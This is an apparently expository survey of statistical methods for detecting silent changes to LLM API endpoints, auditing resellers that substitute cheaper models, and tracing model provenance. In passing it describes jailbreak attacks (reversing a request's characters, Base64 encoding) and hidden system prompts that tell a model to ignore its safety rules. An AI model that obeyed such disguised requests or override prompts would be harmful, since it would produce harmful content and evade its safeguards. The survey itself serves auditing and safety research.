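The tester then has to decide whether the measured MMD is too large to be due to chance. A permutation test does this by mixing the old and new answers together, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculating the MMD, many times over. The p-value is the share of splits that give an MMD at least as large as the measured one. A tester who reports a change whenever the p-value is below 5% will raise a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed.

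Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open models. They asked each model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, collecting an average of ten answers per passage. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the changes. These included quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, and a hidden statistical watermark in the text. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and probed with Wikipedia passages. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect, except within the Llama family. For example, the test distinguished Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B 76% of the time.

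The test can detect a change over time by comparing an endpoint's new answers with its old ones. It can also compare an endpoint's answers with those from the published weights, which is useful for checking resellers. In summer 2024, this second comparison flagged 11 of 31 endpoints that offered Llama models.

The method's main drawback for monitoring is cost. Each comparison needs 250 new answers of up to 50 tokens, which becomes expensive if repeated every hour.

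### Log-probability tracking

Some endpoints can return the log probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens with a single reply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to monitor an endpoint by sending the prompt "x" and requesting a one-token reply.

A tester can't simply check whether the numbers are identical, because rounding makes them fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues recorded GPT-4.1's replies to "x" for two weeks and found that each token's log probability moved around a steady average. Their method therefore compares averages:

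1. Send "x" several times in an earlier period and the same number of times in a later one, and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens.
2. List every token that appears in any reply. If a reply doesn't include one of them, give that token the lowest log probability in the reply, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability in each period. Call the averages aᵢ and bᵢ for token i.
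4. Calculate the average gap over all n tokens:

   S = (1/n) × sum over i of |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

5. Shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 before and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.3 after, S would be (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.17. Whether that indicates a change depends on how much the endpoint normally fluctuates, which the shuffling accounts for.

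Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. It makes 58 altered versions of an open model by fine-tuning it, removing weights, or adding random noise to the weights. The changes range from drastic to very small, such as fine-tuning on a single example. They used it on five models to compare log-probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a simpler method that repeatedly asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Each method is scored by its AUC, which here is the chance that it rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged copy.

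| Method | AUC | Cost per year | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | 1/1,024 or less |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 1/16 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 | 1/2 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Each test in the benchmark compared two sets of ten replies per prompt, so collecting the data for one comparison at this rate would take 20 hours. Collecting ten replies per prompt every hour would cost ten times as much, or only about $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking.

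All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. A single LoRA step moved one model's weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning did. TinyChange contains only changes to the weights, so the scores don't measure how well the methods would detect a new system prompt or different serving software.

### Suspected changes on 189 endpoints

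Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers hourly for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes, so it isn't known how many were real. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to the researchers. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

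The researchers compared each day's 24 replies with the next day's. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The method can detect far smaller changes in the laboratory, so the count probably leaves out many minor ones.

None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change under this rule, including the dated GPT-4o snapshot that gave opposite results in 2026. If OpenAI's configuration labels varied as much in 2025 as they did in 2026, most of that variation had little effect on the answers.

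Log-probability tracking works only where the endpoint returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. Providers can also make tracking more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output. If the model used all 16, a year of hourly requests would cost about $1.70 instead of $0.14.

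### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Because most endpoints return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., ICML 2026) uses prompts whose text answers are unusually sensitive to small changes in the model. Its method, B3IT, relies on border inputs, which are prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

At a very low temperature, the software nearly always picks the token with the highest score. If one token is well ahead, a small change to the weights won't change the answer. But if two tokens are tied for the highest score, the software picks each about half the time. Almost any change to the weights will put one of them slightly ahead, and that token will then appear nearly every time.

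The mathematics is simple when only two tokens matter. Let g be the gap between their scores and T the temperature. The probability of the leading token is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

If a change to the weights alters the gap by a small amount d, then p changes by about p(1 − p)d/T. This is the signal. The noise comes from random sampling, and a single draw has variance p(1 − p). Squaring the signal and dividing by the variance gives the strength of the evidence from one draw:

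signal-to-noise ratio = p(1 − p) × d² / T².

For a tie, p is 1/2, so the ratio is d²/(4T²), which grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token leads by g, p(1 − p) is roughly e^(−g/T), which shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio falls towards zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio is 25d² for a tie and about 0.0000002d² for a lead of 2.

Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary and any number of tied tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable if one token has the highest score, and ever easier to detect if two or more tie for it. They call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. The exception is a change that moves all the tied tokens' scores by exactly the same amount, but almost no direction of change does this. The proof doesn't require knowing the model's weights, so a black-box tester can rely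 on it.

Ties between two tokens' scores are fairly common in practice, though they would almost never occur in exact arithmetic. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to small differences between runs. B3IT therefore benefits from the randomness that makes log probabilities hard to compare.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. If two answers are evenly tied, three tries produce both of them 75% of the time. The tester then collects 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference and later checks the endpoint with three new answers per prompt.

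### False alarms from three draws

The simplest rule is to report a change if a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. Suppose two tokens are evenly tied and nothing has changed. The rule gives a false alarm if either set happens to contain only one of the two tokens. Chauvin and colleagues bound the probability of this for k tied tokens, n₁ reference draws and n₂ later draws:

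false alarm ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

With k = 2, n₁ = 50 and n₂ = 3, the first term is negligible and the second is 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. Missed changes are much rarer. If the tie has broken and only one of the tokens now appears, the rule misses the change only if all 50 reference draws gave that token, which has probability (1/2)⁵⁰.

A false-alarm rate of 25% is far too high, so B3IT uses five prompts. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues measured how far the new answers to each prompt were from the reference answers and averaged the five distances. Reporting a change whenever any of the five prompts showed a mismatch would have raised the false-alarm rate to 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' frequencies in the two sets of answers. If the reference is an even split between two tokens,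 three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17.

When a change breaks all five ties, the average distance is 0.5. An unchanged endpoint reaches that level only if each of the five prompts gives three identical answers, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A tester who checked every hour would still get about nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait to see whether an apparent change lasts.

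Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for a complete check every hour. For the same money, a cheaper version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT did nearly as well as log-probability tracking without needing log probabilities. Its AUC was 0.87 even for models fine-tuned on a single example.

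### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

A method that depends on ties is useful only if real endpoints have them. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after 2,000 when they included models that reason before answering. Reasoning models cost more to test because the tester has to pay for the reasoning tokens. Two endpoints hid the reasoning completely, so the tester couldn't see the model's first token.

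Border inputs are largely specific to one model. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another host's endpoint for the same model were 2.4 times those of other prompts. When the endpoints served different models, the odds were almost no higher (1.07 times). A tester may therefore have to search for new border inputs after a real change to the model.

In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

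Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model twice the size. Customers who didn't read the changelog could have used the new model without knowing it. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version a few days earlier, and the researchers suggest that the other hosts may have done something similar, but they have no direct evidence.

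### The Stability Monitor

B3IT needs prompts chosen for each endpoint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stability Monitor, which sends the same prompts to every endpoint and so also allows comparisons between hosts. It makes 800 short requests for each fingerprint and typically takes a new fingerprint every few hours.

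It uses an embedding to turn the first token of each answer into a list of numbers. For each prompt it then calculates the energy distance between the old and new answers,

2 × E|a − b| − E|a − a′| − E|b − b′|,

where |a − b| is the distance between two lists. This has the same structure as the MMD, with distances in place of similarities. The monitor adds up the results for all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

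A tester who checked an unchanged endpoint every hour and reported every p-value below 5% would get more than 400 false alarms a year. To avoid this, the Stability Monitor converts the p-values into e-values and combines them over time. An e-value is an evidence score that averages at most 1 while nothing has changed, so a very high score is unlikely to arise by chance even if the tester keeps checking. When the combined evidence passes a set threshold, the monitor records a change and uses the latest fingerprint as its new reference.

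Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on their own server: a different model family, a newer version, different serving software, quantisation and a lower temperature. The monitor detected each of the first four with the first fingerprint taken after the change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. There were no false alarms, but the trial was too small to measure how often they would occur in long use.

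Hosts of the same model differed greatly in stability. In November 2025, almost every new fingerprint of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct on DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. An endpoint like DeepInfra's may route requests among several kinds of hardware. If so, it is always somewhat unstable, and its alarms don't correspond to separate events.

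### What caused a change

An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but not why. In December 2025 the Stability Monitor reported a change on an endpoint run by the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. New weights or a new system prompt could have caused the same kind of alarm. Log-probability tracking also found a change on the provider Chutes, where the tokens' names changed but their probabilities didn't. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer.

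They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change in the answers, because it can affect an application or experiment whatever the cause. A customer deciding what to do next also needs to know the cause. If several hosts offer the model and only one changes, the host's software or hardware is a more likely cause than new weights from the developer. If the endpoint starts charging for more input tokens on the same prompt, the provider may have added hidden text. If the model's weights are published, the tester can also run a copy and check whether the endpoint's old or new answers match it better. None of these clues is conclusive, and only the provider can confirm the cause for a closed model on a single endpoint.

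### Whether the change matters

The size of a statistical difference is only a rough guide to its practical effect. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of Llama endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks, and found a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39). Some pairs had a large MMD but similar accuracy, often because both endpoints failed nearly all the tasks with different wrong answers.

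Sheng and Lu found that no single measure reliably predicts which answers an update will make worse. On programming tasks, predictions based on the shift in token probabilities scored from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.79, depending on the update and on which model's answers they examined. A single step of fine-tuning can also trigger an alarm without making any difference that users would notice, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to rerun the application's own tests.

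A model may have changed even if no test raises an alarm. Tests that check only the first token can miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. A provider that recognises the monitoring requests could also treat them differently from ordinary traffic.

Intermittent faults are especially easy to miss. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a tester who sent 24 independent requests would have had an 18% chance of reaching a faulty server. When the fault peaked at 16% of requests, the chance would have been 98%, but only about four of the 24 replies would have been affected, which might not move an average enough to trigger an alarm. The routing also tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so a tester with one account could have seen a stable endpoint while other customers repeatedly got worse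 answers.

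## Checking whether a seller serves the model it names

Researchers have audited companies that sell access to language models and found many whose answers don't match the named model's. It is harder to tell whether a seller has substituted a cheaper model or is running the right one with unusual settings.

### Why a seller might substitute a cheaper model

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a million output tokens on OpenRouter cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.42 from DeepSeek-V3.2. A reseller that charged for Opus but sent one request in ten to DeepSeek would cut its bill for output by almost 10%, and customers would have nothing to notice in the other nine requests.

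Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe less drastic substitutions. A host can serve a smaller model from the same family, serve a quantised copy of the right model, or redirect requests to another model when the requested one is overloaded. Redirecting requests need not be dishonest, but a customer who wasn't told still doesn't get the model they paid for.

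### An audit of unofficial resellers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't sell access in some countries, including China, and many researchers find the official prices high, so some people use unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study led by the German security institute CISPA, calls the resellers' services shadow APIs. The researchers began with the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. By tracing the addresses of these shadow APIs to other code, the researchers found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals whose identity customers couldn't verify, and four have since closed.

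The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services. They used LLMmap, which compares a model's answers to eight probes with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched a model other than the one named. Another three matched the named model, but their answers were unusually far from its stored signature.

| Model sold | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
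| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek-V3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason first | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

Some of the 11 failures are more suspicious than others. In the last three rows, the closest match is a newer or larger relative of the model sold. A seller trying to save money has little reason to make that switch, so LLMmap may have confused two related models. The four matches with small open models from other developers look much more suspicious.

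The services also did badly on ordinary tests. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly through Google's own endpoint but averaged 37% through the three resellers, even though all three resellers' endpoints had passed the identity check. The researchers suggest that the resellers served the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. Each reseller's answers also matched those from Google's endpoint on almost exactly the same share of questions, about 49.6%. A shared supplier or setting would explain this, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause.

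Across the 24 endpoints, how much an endpoint charged relative to the official price did not predict its loss of accuracy, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. But when Fang and colleagues audited seven resellers that each sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, they flagged the cheaper version at five of them and the more expensive version at only one.

### Safety research run through resellers

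Researchers often measure how easily an attack makes a model give harmful answers, but if they use a reseller, they may be testing another model or a degraded version of the right one. *Real Money, Fake Models* tested this with FlipAttack, which disguises a harmful request by reversing its characters. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through each reseller. Testing through one of these resellers would have made the model look considerably safer than it was.

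Errors in the other direction were smaller. Under an attack that encodes the request in Base64, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller. On a test of 100 requests, that difference could come from two or three answers.

These results don't show that any of the 187 papers is wrong, because the researchers didn't repeat the papers' experiments and audited only three of the 17 services. But readers can't tell which of the papers' results would hold on the official endpoint, and in many cases the papers' authors can't either.

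### Did the reseller really serve GLM-4?

LLMmap matched the answers from two resellers' "GPT-5" endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But the method always returns the closest model on its list, even if the true model isn't there. The distances give some idea of how good the match is. OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint was 13.1 from its stored signature, while the resellers' endpoints were 20.9 and 23.5 from GLM-4's. The study doesn't give the distance for a genuine GLM-4 endpoint, so it is hard to tell whether the resellers' distances are normal for that model or show a poor match with everything on the list.

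The endpoints' mathematics scores are a reason to doubt that they serve a model with 9 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, and a model that small should do far worse. The researchers point out that a weak substitute can keep up on some tests, and show that Qwen2.5-7B nearly equals GPT-4o-mini on a set of science questions. But on AIME, Qwen scored 3% and GPT-4o-mini 14%, so this doesn't explain the endpoints' AIME scores well. A strong model missing from the list, or GPT-5 behind a long hidden prompt, would fit those scores better.

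Model Equality Testing, a second method, compares two sets of answers without identifying a model. It also showed that both endpoints differed from the official GPT-5. There is therefore much better evidence that customers weren't getting GPT-5 as OpenAI serves it than that they were getting GLM-4.

### How many flagged sellers are guilty

The CISPA researchers tested their tools on six endpoints of their own. Three served the model they named, and three secretly served another. LLMmap wrongly flagged a correctly labeled endpoint in 3% of checks and missed a substitution in 5%. For Model Equality Testing, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%.

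Even with error rates this low, some flagged sellers will be innocent. Suppose an auditor uses LLMmap to check 1,000 sellers, of whom 100 cheat. It flags 95 of the cheats and 27 of the 900 honest sellers, so about 78% of the 122 flagged sellers are guilty. If only 20 of the 1,000 cheated, that share would be 39%.

Flagging only sellers that fail both tests accuses fewer honest sellers than flagging those that fail either, but it misses more cheats. If the tests' errors are independent and 100 sellers cheat, flagging sellers that fail either test catches 99 cheats but also flags 68 honest sellers, so only 59% of those flagged are guilty. Flagging only those that fail both catches 77 cheats and wrongly flags about one honest seller, so 98% are guilty. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a hidden system prompt could make an honest seller fail both tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends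 avoiding an endpoint that fails any one check. That makes sense for a researcher who can use another seller, but it would be a poor rule for public accusations because it flags too many honest sellers.

The 3% false-positive rate is doubtful because it comes from repeated checks of just three honest endpoints. When Fang and colleagues tried LLMmap on 16 endpoints that served the right model, it flagged five of them, or 31%. At that rate, only a quarter of the flagged sellers in the example would be guilty. With added system prompts, retrieved documents and different temperatures, LLMmap flagged 19 of 30 honest cases and 46 of 60 substitutions. A flag would then raise the probability of guilt from 10% to just 12%. Fang and colleagues developed a rival method and set LLMmap up differently from the CISPA team, but the false alarms have a general cause.

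### Honest sellers also differ

Honest hosts of the same model give different answers because their hardware, software and settings differ. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with greedy decoding, and no host's output exactly matched that of a local copy.

A formatting difference as small as a missing space can make a seller look fraudulent. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Model Equality Testing flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

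A test from October 2026 has the same problem. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare how often the model picks each option with how often a trusted endpoint picks it. When the settings were the same, the test separated all 240 pairings of 16 current models from honest cases, for less than five cents per audit.

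The researchers then kept the right model but changed its settings. Minor changes, such as using the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", made the test flag Claude Sonnet 5.5 up to 31% of the time. Moderate ones, such as asking for answers in JSON, made it flag DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. Miao and colleagues conclude that such a test can't by itself distinguish a change of model from other changes a seller might make.

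Making a test less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more substitutions through. Cai and colleagues measured how easily this happens with quantised models:

- Text classifiers could not tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy was between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing.
- Benchmark scores were nearly equal. Llama-3-70B answered 78.2% of the questions on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version answered 77.8%. A seller that doesn't disclose the temperature can also blame a lower score on that.
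- Model Equality Testing did better on the full substitution of a large model. When only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, however, it raised an alarm no more often than for an honest seller.

Log probabilities gave a stronger signal, but the seller can stop providing them. A seller can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software-only method worked reliably against a seller determined to cheat. The three methods below deal better with honest variation and partial substitution, though a seller that recognised their probes could still evade them.

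### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed their test for open-weight models, which the auditor can run locally. It uses ordinary requests from real conversations, so the seller has little chance of recognising an audit. The steps are:

1. Send each of 100 prompts to the seller once. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy, using the same settings.
2. Score every answer with the local copy. At each position, the copy lists all possible next tokens from most to least probable. Take the logarithm of the actual token's place in this list, and average over the answer.
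3. For each prompt, find where the seller's score falls among the 100 local scores:

   r = (number of lower local scores + U × number of equal ones) / 100,

   where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
4. Test whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the seller runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution as the local answers, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere among them. A different model tends to produce tokens to which the local copy assigns lower probability, which pushes r towards 1.

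The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the n values of r from smallest to largest and calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

With four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the seller's values are 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9, ω² is 0.02. If they are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, ω² is 0.61. An honest seller's ω² exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time.

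Zhu and colleagues average the detection rate over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the average was 39% to 64%. For 8-bit versions it was 5% to 13%, little better than the false-positive rate. The test was best at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with averages of 86% to 89%.

The test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials on Nebius and 99% on Novita, but it flagged the same model on a different local chip less than 10% of the time. The test compares the seller with one particular set-up of the model, so an honest host can fail it by using a different default setting. These results therefore don't prove that either host was cheating.

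### KBF: questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

A closed model such as Claude has no public weights, so the auditor has to compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own endpoint. Fang and colleagues look for answers that stay the same when the settings change. Their method, KBF (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting), uses facts so obscure that a model only just gets them right, or repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

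A useful probe is a question that the named model answers consistently and other models often answer differently. For instance, GPT-5.4 reliably completes "The boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at 1 atm is __ °C" with 126. The answer doesn't have to be correct. Common facts make poor probes because other models give the same answers. Extremely obscure facts are also poor probes because the named model's answer changes each time.

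| Type of question | Model repeats its own answer | Other models give that answer |
|---|---|---|
| At the edge of its knowledge | 84–93% | 44–79% |
| Beyond it | 39–45% | Not reported as a range |
| Common facts | Stable | 78–96% |

KBF has three stages:

1. **Finding questions.** The auditor asks the official endpoint to propose obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, such as chemistry and astronomy. It asks about each fact again under different settings and keeps those with consistent answers. It can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
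2. **Measuring normal variation.** The auditor puts the surviving questions to the official endpoint once more and counts how many answers have changed. From this it calculates p₀, an upper limit on the official endpoint's true rate of change, with 99% confidence.
3. **Testing the seller.** The auditor asks the seller the same questions and counts the answers that differ from the stored ones. If k of n answers differ, it calculates the probability of k or more differences when each has probability p₀. It flags the seller if the result is below 5%.

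For Claude Sonnet 4.6, KBF kept 224 questions, and about three answers (1.3%) changed in the second stage. The upper limit on that rate, p₀, is about 4.4%, so KBF would flag a seller only if at least 16 answers (7%) differed. An honest seller's answers can therefore differ somewhat more often than 1.3% of the time without being flagged.

Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 models from eight families. KBF detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions, defined as those where the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls, but that result alone is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 17%. A further 28 controls in September 2026 also produced no false alarms, which lowers the limit to about 7%.

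KBF was also robust to different settings. Fang and colleagues ran five models with various system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, and compared KBF with other tests. One of these, IRIS, uses the biases models show when asked for random answers.

| Method | Honest cases flagged (of 30) | Substitutions caught (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
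| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |

Because of its tolerance, KBF flagged none of nine hosts that served quantised versions of GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2, so a customer who was promised full precision would need a more sensitive test. It also missed 13 of 85 cases in which the substitute was more expensive than the model named. A stronger model can often recall the same obscure facts as a weaker one, while the reverse is less common.

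The questions also become less reliable as developers change their endpoints. All 16 models still passed after seven weeks, but two failed in the ninth week. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 endpoints after six months, GLM-5's own answers had changed so much that an honest reseller would probably have failed the check.

In an audit of 42 endpoints across 11 reseller platforms, KBF flagged 12. Ten of the 12 were supposed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit. On one platform, 48% of the "Opus" answers differed from the stored ones, compared with 4% for the official endpoint. Other cases were much closer to the threshold.

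### API-TAIL: finding a few odd answers

A seller that substitutes only some answers is harder to catch. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF caught the substitution 95% of the time only once the seller replaced 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published in October by TokenRhythm Technologies, aims to detect substitution at lower rates. Its method relies on the fact that an unusual setting makes all of a seller's answers slightly odd, while partial substitution makes a few answers very odd.

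The auditor needs a local copy of the model, which it uses to measure how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. For each answer, API-TAIL calculates

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation,

where the local copy supplies the expected value and the standard deviation. A typical answer has a z near 0, and one with many unexpected tokens has a high z.

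The audit then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect one answer to each of 200 ordinary prompts.
2. Calculate z for every answer at 151 temperatures between 0.3 and 1.8. Choose the temperature at which the scores add up to as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of the seller's settings, even those other than temperature.
3. Count the answers whose z is still above 3.
4. Flag the seller if the count exceeds a threshold.

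API-TAIL sets its threshold to allow for honest variation. The auditor runs the local copy in 16 to 19 configurations that an honest host might use, with different temperatures, system prompts, precisions and penalties for repeating words. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest audits stay at or below 95% of the time. The threshold is the highest of these counts, which in the tests was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200. If z followed a normal distribution exactly, an honest seller would have 0.3 such answers on average, so most of the threshold is an allowance for real-world differences.

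Mei and colleagues tested API-TAIL on 26 endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B that they judged honest based on public information and a short check. The false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint. They then simulated sellers that replaced 10% of their answers with a substitute's. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and request settings, API-TAIL caught the seller at least 69% of the time. With the same allowance for honest variation, their versions of the rank-based uniformity test and Model Equality Testing never reached that rate.

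The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of one of the models. With short answers, API-TAIL detected it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on the host. With long answers, API-TAIL detected it 69% of the time on one host and almost never on the other. Differences between hosts can therefore hide a real substitution, as well as cause false alarms.

The method also depends on the auditor's list of honest configurations. When Mei and colleagues left the repetition penalties off that list, the false-positive rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. One host that openly adds its own system prompt was flagged in 79% to 99% of audits.

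### Choosing a test

| Test | What the auditor compares with | Requests per audit | Cost per audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the model | 100 | 100 short answers, plus 10,000 generated locally | Flags honest differences in settings; misses 8-bit versions |
| KBF | The official endpoint | About 105–680 questions, up to ten per request | At most $0.67 for the models tested | Misses quantised versions and low rates of substitution |
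| API-TAIL | A local copy of the model | 200 | Under $0.16, plus 2–8 minutes on a graphics chip | Can miss the previous release |
| Five multiple-choice questions (Miao and colleagues) | A trusted endpoint | 250 | $0.003–$0.048 for the models priced | Flags honest differences in settings |

The choice of method depends largely on whether the model is open or closed. No local copy of a closed model is available, which leaves KBF and the multiple-choice test. KBF is the better choice when the seller's settings are unknown, but it needs a one-off search for questions, which cost about $7 for six leading models. For an open model, API-TAIL is the best of the four methods at detecting a seller that replaces one answer in ten. The rank-based test suits a customer who has specified the exact settings and wants to detect any departure from them.

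Customers in countries without official access have no trusted endpoint to compare with. With KBF, a colleague in a supported country could prepare the questions and answers, since the audit itself only requires querying the reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* suggests that research teams have co-authors in supported countries run the experiments.

Researchers who do use a reseller should repeat the check during data collection, since the seller can change models at any time. The study recommends sending a few probes every day or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw answers so that others can examine them. Researchers should also run an ordinary benchmark, because the three Gemini endpoints that lost more than half their medical accuracy would have passed an identity check alone.

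## Tracing whether one model was built from another

Someone who copies a model usually changes it before offering it under a new name. To show the copying, the owner has to find something that survives the changes and wouldn't appear in an independently trained model. Weights provide this evidence much more reliably than answers do, but the owner can't inspect them if the copier offers the model only through an endpoint.

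### Why descent matters

Training a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning an existing one costs far less. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes how this could tempt a startup to download a model whose licence restricts commercial use, fine-tune it, and claim to have trained it from scratch so that the licence no longer seems to apply.

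Buyers also need to know where a model came from. Fine-tuned models can inherit weaknesses from their base model, so a company that learns of a flaw in one model has to find out which of its other models were built from that one. Public records are a poor guide because publishers' claims about a model's origin often go unchecked, according to Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, an article announcing a tool of the same name. The article puts the number of models hosted on the repository Hugging Face at more than 2 million.

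### Why similar answers don't prove descent

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers so much that its parent becomes hard to recognise. When researchers tested LLMmap on derived models, it usually failed to rank the right parent first. Unrelated models can also give similar answers because their developers used similar public text or the same chatbot's answers. For example, fine-tuning a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues made them hard to tell apart.

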